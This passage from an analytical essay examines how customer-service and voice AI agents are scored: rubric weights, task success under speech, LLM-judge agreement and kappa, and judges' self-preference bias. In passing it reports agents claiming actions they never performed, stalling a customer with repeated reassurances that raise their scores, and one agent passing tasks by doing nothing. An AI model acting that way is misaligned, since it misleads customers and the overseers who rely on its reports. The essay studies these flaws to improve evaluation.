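| Hallucination handling | Contains anything absent from the instructions | Admits it can't answer, but stiffly | Handles the gap smoothly and invents nothing |
| Emotional richness | Ignores obvious anger or anxiety | Responds in a simple or stiff way | Notices the feeling and shows real care |

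Xu and colleagues don't print the formula that turns these marks into a score between 0 and 1. The simplest reading is

reply score = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / 2

where mᵢ is the mark on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. The score for the call would then be the average over the agent's replies.

On this reading, serious mistakes can lower the score very little. In a call with ten replies, one invented fact lowers it by 0.02, and one reply that gets 0 for safety lowers it by 0.004. An agent that sounds slightly stiff, with 1 point for naturalness in every reply, loses 0.10. A bank would surely prefer the stiff agent to one that reveals confidential information once, but the second agent would score higher.

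### What reply-by-reply marking misses

A grader has to read the whole conversation to find missing steps, but can judge whether a reply is curt or padded from that reply alone. Scoring each reply separately also shows developers which ones to fix.

Xu and colleagues' reason for scoring replies separately, that a judge loses accuracy when it scores several things at once, applies equally to the dimensions. A grader that marks all eight dimensions of a single reply together is still judging several things at once.

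The bank call contains ten replies from the agent. The marks below are only an illustration, since the published call comes without any.

| Turn | What the agent says | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | It will check every transaction and explain the cause simply | 2 on everything | 1.00 |
| 14 | It will give Zhang a phone number, an email address and a written record of every step | 0 for hallucination handling, since the script offers no written record; 2 on the rest | 0.80 |
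| 16 | Initial findings suggest an automatic deduction, and the bank will refund the money with interest if it was at fault | 0 for hallucination handling, since there are no findings; 2 on the rest | 0.80 |

If the other seven replies get full marks, the call scores 0.96. A stricter grader might also give 0 for hallucination handling in turn 6, where the agent says an investigation is already under way, and in turn 18, where it promises that Zhang's card use won't be affected. The grader might deduct one point each for coherence and intent understanding in turns 4 and 10, which contain little beyond courtesies. The call would still score 0.89, well above the 0.68 it got for task flow in the earlier illustration.

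Zhang, the customer, asks about the 200 yuan in turns 3, 5 and 15. In turns 6, 8, 10 and 16, the agent tells him, in different words each time, that it is investigating or soon will. Any one of these replies is reasonable, but together they stall him until the end of the call. The redundancy criteria cover the length and repetitiveness of a reply, but none of the eight dimensions measures whether the customer is getting closer to an answer.

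Stalling can even improve the agent's score, since ten more reassurances with full marks would raise the average from 0.96 to 0.98. A grader that sees the earlier messages could give repeated reassurances a lower coherence score, but the agent can avoid this by varying its wording.

### Are the two dimensions separate?

The interaction-quality score in VoiceAgentEval seems to depend partly on progress in the task, although the paper presents it as independent of the particular business task. A reply gets full marks for coherence only if it concentrates on advancing the task. Noise resistance requires the agent to keep the procedure moving, and the criteria for intent understanding also mention progress on the task. These three dimensions carry 36% of the weight, so an agent that drifts from the procedure can lose points in both the interaction-quality score and the task score.

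Some of the scores overlap. Step 2 of the bank's procedure is to apologise and win the customer's trust, so the same apology counts towards both task-flow compliance and emotional richness. Within the interaction score, an agent that finds the customer's real need behind confused speech earns credit for both intent understanding and noise resistance.

Hallucination handling also depends on the task, because a claim counts as invented if the agent's instructions don't support it. If the agent told Zhang that his banking app might show the name of the charge, it would score 0 because the script doesn't mention an app, even if the advice were true and useful. The rule penalizes agents for making up compensation, which a bank wants to prevent, and it lets the grader check replies against the instructions without knowing anything about banking. But it measures obedience to the script more than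 truthfulness, and gives a helpful fact that isn't in the script the same score as a false promise.

The published scores offer one way to test whether task-flow compliance and interaction quality are separate. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between them is about 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. It also can't show whether the criteria overlap, because a generally capable model would tend to do well on both scores even if they had nothing in common. A better test would be to remove references to the task from the criteria and score the same replies again, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this.

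### Quality and success in ToolTurns

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring the quality of a dialogue separately from its success. The benchmark has 2,620 problems in which an agent looks things up with online tools. Each starts with a vague request and later adds two follow-ups. For example, a user asks when the "big game" is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October.

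An LLM judge scores the whole dialogue on five aspects, with a separate call to the model for each:

- **Correctness (0.30):** whether the final answer is right according to what the tools returned.
- **Consistency (0.20):** whether the agent's claims match the tools' output.
- **Relevance (0.20):** whether its messages address the request.
- **Efficiency (0.20):** whether it uses few tool calls and turns.
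- **Adaptability (0.10):** whether it copes with vague requests, clarifications and corrections.

Each of the three requests is also judged on whether the user fully got what they needed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 69.6% of the requests and all three in 39.8% of the dialogues.

The two kinds of score put the nine models in very different orders, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score, 0.817, but resolved 56.3% of requests, fewer than any other model except GPT-OSS-120B. GLM-5.2 ranked second in requests resolved (67.9%) but seventh in quality. Scoring success by full dialogue instead of by request hardly changed the order (rank correlation 0.97).

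In one dialogue, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests. Gholami and colleagues explain that an agent can make a few sensible calls and write a fluent answer that isn't what the user asked for. GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 tool calls per dialogue, the fewest of any model, which helped its efficiency score, but it gave up on the request in 6.9% of its final answers. It still scored 0.861 on the correctness aspect, almost as high as Opus 4.8's 0.866, presumably because an answer can agree with the tools' output and still leave the request unmet.

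Some of the disagreement could come from a weakness in the success score. The judge receives only the tool results for the current request, so it may fail an agent that correctly reuses a fact from an earlier request. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this affects the ranking.

Small differences in quality scores may also mean little. Each aspect has five levels, 0.25 apart, so a gap of 0.01 in an aspect's average is equivalent to one model scoring a single level higher in 4% of dialogues. In VoiceAgentEval, one point on a dimension is worth half of that dimension's score, and five of the 12 models have interaction scores between 0.951 and 0.958. Raising about one mark in 70 by a point would produce that gap of 0.007, if those marks were spread evenly over the dimensions.

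### The customer's effort and preference

Another measure of a conversation is how much work the customer had to do. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) defines a User Effort Score that counts how often users repeat themselves, correct the agent or restate something, for instance by spelling out a name. The score can be high even if the agent completes the task. In the bank call, it would count at least turns 5 and 15, in which Zhang repeats his question, and so would reflect the stalling that the marks for single replies miss.

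The same benchmark counts the turns an agent needs to recover from an error and compares the length of the conversation with that of the shortest possible one. Two judge models gave effort scores that were never more than 0.04 apart. But all the scores lay between 0.41 and 0.51, so the measure barely distinguished the conditions that Purwar and Choudhary compared. The scores may also understate the effort, since simulated customers tend to be easier on the agent than real ones.

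Data on people's preferences are available for speech models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a leaderboard called *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. It draws on an experiment in which people carry out the same scenario, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed models and say which they prefer. The results become Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins comparisons. The company also checks whether each conversation ended with the correct action.

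| Model | Preference rating | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1089 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1074 | 93.2% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1059 | 94.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 931 | 91.5% |

Under the standard Elo formula, people would choose the first model over the last about 71% of the time, although the first fails about three times as many tasks. Across the 23 models with both figures, the rank correlation is about 0.39. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 do well on both measures, so a developer doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. But a company that chose its agent by preference alone could get one that fails a quarter of its customers.

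### What speech adds

Besides the text scores, Xu and colleagues define 15 measures for speech, but they publish no results for any of them.

Six of the measures concern speech recognition. The best known is the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, I is the number it inserted, D is the number it left out, and N is the number of words the person said. Suppose Zhang says "the card ends in three three three three" and the system leaves out one "three". The error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Leaving out "the" would give the same rate, even though it wouldn't matter. For this reason there is a separate measure for names, places and technical terms, along with measures for accents and background noise.

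Another six measures concern the agent's voice, including its clarity, whether its emotion suits its words, and how it pronounces numbers and symbols. The remaining three cover the exchange itself:

- **Selective attention:** the share of dialogues in which the agent understands the caller despite noise.
- **Response delay:** the time from the caller's last word to the agent's first. Xu and colleagues set no limit for an acceptable delay.
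- **Interruptions within 500 ms:** how often the agent stops talking within half a second of the caller cutting in. They chose this limit because people generally notice longer delays.

Some of these definitions need work before anyone can use them. The interruption measure divides fast stops by successful interruptions only, so an agent that ignores nine interruptions in ten could score 100% by stopping quickly for the tenth. The paper also defines the rejection rate in two opposite ways, as the share of unintelligible input that the system correctly rejects in one table and the share of valid input that it wrongly rejects in another.

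### How much success is lost on the phone

τ-Voice has such results, and measures task success in the same calls. Ray and colleagues kept the tasks, tools and policies of the text version, so the difference in success shows what happens when an agent has to speak. Three voice models from late 2025 and early 2026 completed 31% to 51% of the 278 tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions. With varied accents, background noise and callers who interrupted, they completed 26% to 38%. GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

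Reasoning also contributes to this gap. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, which a voice agent can hardly do while someone waits on the line. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than the best voice model on clear speech. The harder conditions lowered the voice models' scores by another 5 to 14 points.

The team added the conditions to the retail tasks one at a time to see which ones lowered success. On average, accents lowered it by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between models, with accents lowering success by 18 points for xAI's model but only 1 point for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these results are a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

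Many calls failed at the identity check because agents misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out, and couldn't continue. Purwar and Choudhary found the same weakness. In their retail tasks, which depend on such checks, the success rate by voice was 67% to 80% of the rate in text, compared with 86% to 104% in telecom. Ray and colleagues also found errors unrelated to hearing, such as an agent telling the caller it had updated the shipping address when it hadn't changed anything.

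τ-Voice reports the quality of the conversation in four measures of its own, next to task success:

| Voice model from | Tasks completed | Delay | Responsiveness | Turns interrupted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |

Delay is how long the agent takes to reply, and to stop talking when the caller interrupts. Responsiveness combines how often it replies with how often it stops when interrupted. Selectivity is how well the agent ignores sounds that need no response, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a remark to someone else in the room. OpenAI's model replied to everyone and reacted fastest, but it also reacted to nearly every cough. xAI's model completed the most tasks but talked over the caller almost once per turn. A single quality score would hide these differences,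 and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) recommends reporting a voice model's abilities separately.

Success rates have risen quickly since then. According to Ray and colleagues, the best voice agent went from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model that reasons. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Jarvis* that GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra had reached 81.7% on the public leaderboard by October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the voice model handles the talking and can pass harder reasoning and actions to another model. Compared with the 85% for text, the loss from speech is now only a few points, though the text figure comes from older models.

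Scores on τ-Voice 2.0, a newer version, are lower. Artificial Analysis gives 79.9% for Phonic 1, 74.5% for GPT-Live-1 with Astra and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0. These three scores aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-Live-1 had extra instructions and a caller whose speech the simulator generated in real time. Comparing scores from different sources is riskier still. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scores 67.3% on the public leaderboard but 52.1% in a run by Artificial Analysis that *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* cites. The most likely reason is that the two scores come from different versions of the test, because that run's score for GPT-Realtime-2 also appears under τ-Voice 2.0.

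The software that coordinates the talking model and the reasoning model also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced only that software, keeping both models fixed, and the number of completed tasks rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. The old program completed none of the tasks that require a change to the database, so its 29 successes resemble those of the agent that passed τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. The new program also records how much of each answer the caller heard. If the caller interrupts after three words, the program doesn't count the answer as delivered, although a transcript of the agent's intended answer would look complete.

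## How far the graders can be trusted

Apart from database comparisons and a few other program checks, the scores described so far come from an LLM judge that reads the dialogue. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the final score, and a reader can't tell where they are. In 2026, several teams measured the size of this problem by giving the same conversations to different judges, or to both judges and people.

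### What makes a dialogue hard to mark

A SimpleQA grader compares a short answer with an answer key, while a grader of the bank call has to connect turns that are far apart, such as noticing that the agent never gives the phone number it promised in turn 14.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines faults of this kind in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy they have just remembered, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the reply, a grader must compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems. The judge's criteria had no category for half of them, which concerned matters such as the cart, safety or order confirmation.

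The judge still often detected these faults. In 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the only other categories were intent and personalisation. The company's automatic release check did worse, flagging none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. This was mainly because nobody had connected the check to the judge's marks. This is one small company's system, but any benchmark can obscure faults in the same way if its criteria don't cover them.

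LLM judges can also miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate medical notes and removed, added or altered a fact. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that language models in general locate inserted text much more easily than they notice removed text.

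Rewording the judge's instructions and taking votes didn't solve this, but listing the facts from the consultation and checking each one against the note helped. VoiceAgentEval's checklist already works like this, with specific questions such as "did the agent ask for the last four digits of the ID card?" Even so, the two methods that Fox and colleagues recommend caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A business checklist is probably easier to apply because it is written in advance, whereas their methods had to extract the facts from each consultation.

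A good impression on one criterion can also raise a grader's marks on the others, which is called a halo effect. A polite agent, for example, might get credit for steps it skipped. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found such an effect in 12 models that marked essays, though some human raters showed it just as strongly. To avoid this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge mark one criterion at a time in its main runs.

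### Five judges, one set of conversations

The most direct evidence on customer service comes from Dialpad, which sells business phone and support software. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios derived from real support calls. In one type of task, the agent reschedules a technician's visit. It has to verify the caller's name before revealing the appointment, avoid promising an exact arrival time, and summarise the change before making it. The agent uses simulated versions of the company's tools, and Gemma-4-31B plays every customer.

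A program first checks that the agent called every required tool, that it recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and that the conversation ended. Each of five LLM judges then reads the agent's instructions, the goal, the whole conversation and the program's findings, without being told which model was the agent. Each judge classifies the outcome and scores workflow adherence, tool use, guardrail compliance (respecting restrictions such as identity checks), communication and efficiency from 1 to 5. It also flags any action the agent claimed to have taken but didn't.

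A fixed pass rule turns these marks into a verdict. A conversation passes only if it meets every condition:

- The agent completed the task, correctly transferred the customer to a person, or correctly said that the request was out of scope.
- Workflow adherence is at least 4.
- Guardrail compliance is at least 4.
- The agent claimed no action that it hadn't performed.
- The program found no failure.

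The marks for communication, tool use and efficiency don't affect the verdict. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed for seven of the 17 models, with the judges ordered roughly from strict to lenient.

| Agent | Program's checks alone | Judges' mean | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6 | 45.0 | 33.8 | 36.6 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 58.6 |
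| GPT-5.4-mini | 90.0 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 37.0 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 86.2 | 26.6 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 22.6 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 21.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |

All five judges rank GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate is 33.8% when GPT-5.5 is the judge and 58.6% when Gemma-4-31B is. A company would conclude that the agent fails about two in three customers if it used GPT-5.5, but that it satisfies most of them if it used Gemma-4-31B.

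The pass rule probably magnifies the difference between judges. GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 an average mark of 3.25 for workflow adherence, while Gemma gave it 4.03. The gap is less than one point on a five-point scale, but the cutoff is 4, so many conversations that narrowly fail under one judge will narrowly pass under the other. Gemma gave the highest average marks of the five judges on every dimension. It also played the customer in every conversation it marked, though the study doesn't show that this made it more lenient.

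The program's checks are too weak to replace a judge. Ministral-8B passes 86.8% of them, more than Qwen3.5-9B, but the judges pass it only 10.8% of the time on average, and every judge ranks Qwen higher. The program can confirm that the agent called the right tools and that the conversation ended, but not that the agent followed the policy or told the customer the truth.

The study can't show which judge is right, because nobody marked the conversations by hand. Each judge also marked each conversation only once, so some of the disagreement may come from random variation in a judge's verdicts.

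### Agreement beyond chance

On average, two of the five judges gave the same verdict on 84.2% of conversations. That sounds high, but most conversations fail, and two judges who fail nearly everything will often agree even if they pick the failures at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each judge assigned passes and fails at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The ten pairs of judges averaged 0.524, or about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

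Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between pairs of graders. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed on 87.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.559. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma agreed on 83.6% but had a higher kappa, 0.598. Solving the kappa formula for p_e gives chance agreement of about 72% for the first pair, which graded most conversations as failures, and 59% for the second.

### VoiceAgentEval's human checks

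Xu and colleagues report two agreement figures for VoiceAgentEval, both without a kappa. The first is over 95%, for the automatic split of procedures into steps. It supports the checklist but doesn't show whether the judge marks a call correctly against it. An LLM judge with a perfect checklist could still give credit for an identity check that never happened. Kappa doesn't apply to this figure without more detail, because it needs a fixed set of items that both sides classified.

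The second figure, 90%, does compare the judge's interaction scores with those of human experts. The leading models score around 0.955 on interaction. On the simplest reading of the scoring formula, this means that between 91% and 96% of their marks, weighted by dimension, are 2s, the top mark.

A hypothetical example shows what this could do to the 90%. Suppose the judge and a human expert each give the top mark 92% of the time, and count the two lower marks as one category. Out of 1,000 marks, 90% agreement would look like this:

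| | Human gives top mark | Human gives lower mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives top mark** | 870 | 50 |
| **Judge gives lower mark** | 50 | 30 |

Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.32

The judge finds only 30 of the 80 faults that the human found, and reports 50 that the human didn't. A judge that gave every answer the top mark would agree with the human 92% of the time, more than this judge's 90%, while finding no faults. If the judge and the human each gave the top mark only 70% of the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.76.

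VoiceAgentEval's real kappa could be higher or lower than 0.32, but other papers report gaps like the one in the example. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, a judge and human raters gave exactly the same mark to 86.7% of one system's sampled dialogues. The weighted kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the human ratings were high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns summaries of legal cases, one criterion had 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11.

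*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because it can fall sharply when nearly all labels are the same. It reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently and would give 0.80 and 0.88 for the table above. This objection to kappa is fair if the aim is to describe how often two raters agree overall. But a developer who wants to find bad replies needs to know that the judge missed 50 of 80 faults, which neither alternative shows.

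Xu and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing a table for each dimension that compares the judge's marks with the human marks, along with the number of replies, the number of experts and how well the experts agreed with one another. For task-flow compliance, they would also need to publish the same table for the marks on individual steps. Finally, they would need to name the judge model and say whether 90% means identical marks or close ones.

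Xu and colleagues reached 90% agreement by revising the judge's prompt in response to expert feedback. If they measured this on the same dialogues they used for the revisions, agreement on new dialogues is probably lower.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Chen and colleagues gave the language model a smaller role in TurnFlow. It reads the agent's final reply, with the conversation for context, and answers narrow questions written for that scenario. In the inventory scenario, the questions would cover whether the reply addresses each risk and whether it approves the enlarged plan. The prompt instructs the model not to decide whether the agent passed. A program decides that, using rules about what the reply must and must not contain, which alternatives are acceptable, and which errors mean failure regardless of the rest of the reply. In scenarios where the plan no longer makes sense, the model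 must also quote the words that support its answer.

Dialpad's verdicts also come from a fixed rule, but the rule depends on opinions, such as whether workflow adherence deserves a 3 or a 4. TurnFlow's questions about the text are more factual, so judges have less room to differ in strictness.

Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the model that extracts the evidence while keeping the replies and rules fixed. Any two of the three models they tried led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of 588 cases. On 50 cases that people also graded, each model's verdicts matched the human verdicts 88% to 90% of the time.

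These percentages are more informative than VoiceAgentEval's because the verdicts are more evenly split, with 241 passes and 347 fails. Chance alone would produce about 52% agreement, so 92% to 96% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83 to 0.92. If the 50 human-marked cases had a similar split, their 90% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.79. That sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

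Chen and colleagues also filtered the scenarios for consistency before publishing the benchmark. They judged each candidate scenario 15 times for each of four models and removed it if any verdict changed, so the remaining scenarios are easy for the judge to mark consistently. Severe instability was rare even without filtering. In a separate sample of 100 unfiltered scenarios, 96 had at most one inconsistent verdict per model. TurnFlow's judge benefits more from having only one final reply to mark, whereas a grader of the bank call has to find evidence in ten.

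Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models can share the same mistake. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) argues that a judge's consistency across repeated runs doesn't show that it is accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the first of two answers gives the same verdict every time, whether or not that answer is better.

Other studies also suggest that narrow questions help graders agree with people. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) judges each subgoal of an agent's dialogue separately, and *SLR-Eval* (2026) does the same for each criterion of a software specification. Their graders agree with people more closely than those in the two studies below that judge whole dialogues or requests.

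| Study | What the judge marked | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | One subgoal | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *SLR-Eval* | One criterion | 0.74 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness of a dialogue | 0.70 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Whether the agent met a request | 0.68 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Five aspects of quality | 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence of a dialogue | 0.51 |

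The tasks differ, so the table allows only a rough comparison. The top figure is also somewhat inflated, because *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* takes a majority vote over several runs and counts ambiguous cases as agreement. The 0.74 for *SLR-Eval* is easier to interpret. Two people who marked the same criteria had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, so a single judge was about as good as another person on that task.

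VoiceAgentEval could adopt TurnFlow's method for its checklist. For the identity check, the judge would have to quote the turn where the agent asks for the ID digits. A program could then confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript at the right point in the procedure. If the judge found nothing to quote, the step would fail. This would help less with naturalness or emotional richness, because no particular words determine those scores.

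### Judges and their own model families

A judge may favour particular agents, as well as being strict or lenient in general. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as an instruction to use no commas. Because they knew the correct verdicts, they could count how often a judge passed an output that had failed. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake when they had written the output themselves.

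In the most extreme result, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures on coding problems as those of unrelated models. However, its verdicts were 97% correct overall, so this ratio compares small numbers of errors. On HealthBench, a medical chat test with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, measured against the majority view of five judges.

Using several judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Marking one criterion at a time, the usual precaution against halo effects, made the bias slightly worse than marking all the criteria together.

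Judges also tend to prefer answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers, none of them the judge's own. A judge from a strong family can look biased merely because that family's models write better answers, so the team compared different judges on the same answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three. The effect may differ in size for customer calls, because these were older models judging single answers, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges compare answers side by side than when they mark each one separately.

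The Dialpad results are weak evidence that judges favor their own model's conversations to some extent. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were similarly strict judges, and for most agents the pass rates they gave differed by no more than about three points. But GPT-5 passed 22.6% of its own conversations, while GPT-5.5 passed 13.0% of them. The next largest gap, 5.8 points, was for GPT-5-mini, a close relative of GPT-5. There are no human marks to check against, so GPT-5.5 may instead have been too harsh on both agents.

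VoiceAgentEval carries the same risk, because its unnamed judge could belong to the same family as one or more of the 12 models it ranks. The top two models are so close that a much smaller preference than those above could decide which ranks first.

### Rankings and pass rates

As with simulated customers, an error that affects every agent equally does less damage than one that depends on the agent. A judge's mark can be split into three parts:

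mark = quality of the work + severity of the judge + this judge's reaction to this work

Only the third part can change the order of the results. In the essay study, *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes 14.3% of the variation in marks to this part, the combination of judge and essay, and 16.7% to severity. Averaging over many essays or conversations reduces the third part if it is random, but not if the judge consistently favours one agent.

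Rankings stay the same when the judge changes if the gaps between agents are large. All five Dialpad judges ranked the same four models highest, in the same order. Lower down, GPT-5-mini ranked 9th of 17 with Gemma as judge but 15th with GPT-5.5. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, three judges and a human reference all produced the same ranking, although the judges were slightly more lenient than the humans. However, programs do most of the scoring in WorldBench, and only two of its seven evaluation functions use an LLM judge.

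In a harder test of rankings, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* took pairs of systems whose coherence differed significantly according to human raters. The judge put 84.3% of those pairs in the right order. It can therefore be useful for comparing systems despite a kappa of only 0.51, but it got about one pair in six wrong even where people saw a clear difference.

Absolute pass rates don't survive. GPT-5.4's 33.8% and 58.6% come from the same conversations and the same pass rule, and averaging them to 45.0% doesn't make the result correct. To estimate how many conversations really succeed, a company needs people to mark a sample. From that sample it can work out how often the judge passes good conversations (g) and bad ones (b), and then correct the measured pass rate m:

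true pass rate = (m − b) / (g − b)

For example, if a judge passes 90% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones, a measured pass rate of 45% implies a true rate of about 36%. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of correction but point out that it doesn't work for a judge that reports no failures. The correction also assumes that g and b are the same for every agent. If the judge favours agents from its own model family, the company needs a separate human-marked sample for each agent it wants to compare.

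## Combining the two scores

VoiceAgentEval gives each model one final number, a weighted average of the task-flow score and the interaction score:

Final = 0.55 × TFC + 0.45 × GIC

The combined score for the top model, doubao-1.5-32k, is 0.55 × 0.8331 + 0.45 × 0.9554 = 0.8881. A company that picks the model with the highest combined score also accepts the designers' weighting of missed steps against stiff replies.

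### What each part is worth

Both scores combine smaller parts, and substituting their formulas into the final formula gives each part's share of the total. The shares for the parts of the interaction score assume that GIC is a plain weighted average of the marks.

| Part | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Key nodes completed | 27.0% |
| All nodes completed | 11.6% |
| Steps in the right order | 16.5% |
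| Naturalness, coherence, hallucination handling | 9.0% each |
| Redundancy, emotional richness, intent understanding | 4.5% each |
| Noise resistance | 2.7% |
| Safety issues | 1.8% |

Some of these proportions are hard to defend. In the bank call, where three of the eight nodes are key, an agent that skips the identity check loses about 0.10 before any penalty for order, while an agent that invents something in every reply loses 0.09. If doubao-1.5-32k's safety score dropped from full marks to 0 in every reply of every call, its final score would fall by 0.018, which would move it from first place to fourth.

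### Twelve models and other weights

The table shows the 2025 results, with each model's rank under the published weight for TFC and under two others.

| Model | TFC | GIC | Final | Rank at 0.55 | Rank at 0.30 | Rank at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubao-1.5-32k | 0.8331 | 0.9554 | 0.8881 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8204 | 0.9568 | 0.8818 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.8339 | 0.9248 | 0.8748 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
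| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8016 | 0.9578 | 0.8719 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7986 | 0.9510 | 0.8672 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8072 | 0.9258 | 0.8606 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7764 | 0.9283 | 0.8448 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7544 | 0.9530 | 0.8438 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7683 | 0.8821 | 0.8195 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.7522 | 0.8944 | 0.8162 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
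| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7767 | 0.8250 | 0.7984 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.7095 | 0.8894 | 0.7904 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Every model scores 0.05 to 0.20 lower on TFC than on GIC. The two scores have no common unit, so the gap does not show that models converse better than they follow procedures. An agent gets full interaction marks (GIC) for a reply with nothing wrong in it, but earns task-flow credit (TFC) only by remembering and carrying out each step. Stricter interaction criteria could close the gap without any change in the models.

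Claude 4 Sonnet is first on TFC but third overall because of its lower GIC. The TFC weight w at which it draws level with GPT-4.1 satisfies

0.8339w + 0.9248(1 − w) = 0.8204w + 0.9568(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.70. To pass doubao-1.5-32k, it would need a weight above about 0.97, because it leads by only 0.0008 on TFC and trails by 0.0306 on GIC.

Doubao-1.5-32k comes first for any TFC weight from about 0.10 to 0.97, so the winner hardly depends on the weights. The lower ranks depend on them more. With equal weights, which are as easy to justify as 55 to 45, Gemini 2.5 Flash would overtake Claude 4 Sonnet for third place, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would overtake Claude 3.5 Sonnet for seventh. These rankings treat the scores as exact, but some of the gaps may be due to chance.

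### Stated weights and actual influence

A part of the score affects the ranking only if models differ on it. ToolTurns' quality score weights consistency and efficiency equally, at 0.20 each, but the nine models' consistency scores span only 0.09 while their efficiency scores span 0.26. Gholami and colleagues point out that efficiency therefore produces more of the differences in the total than any other aspect, although correctness has the largest weight.

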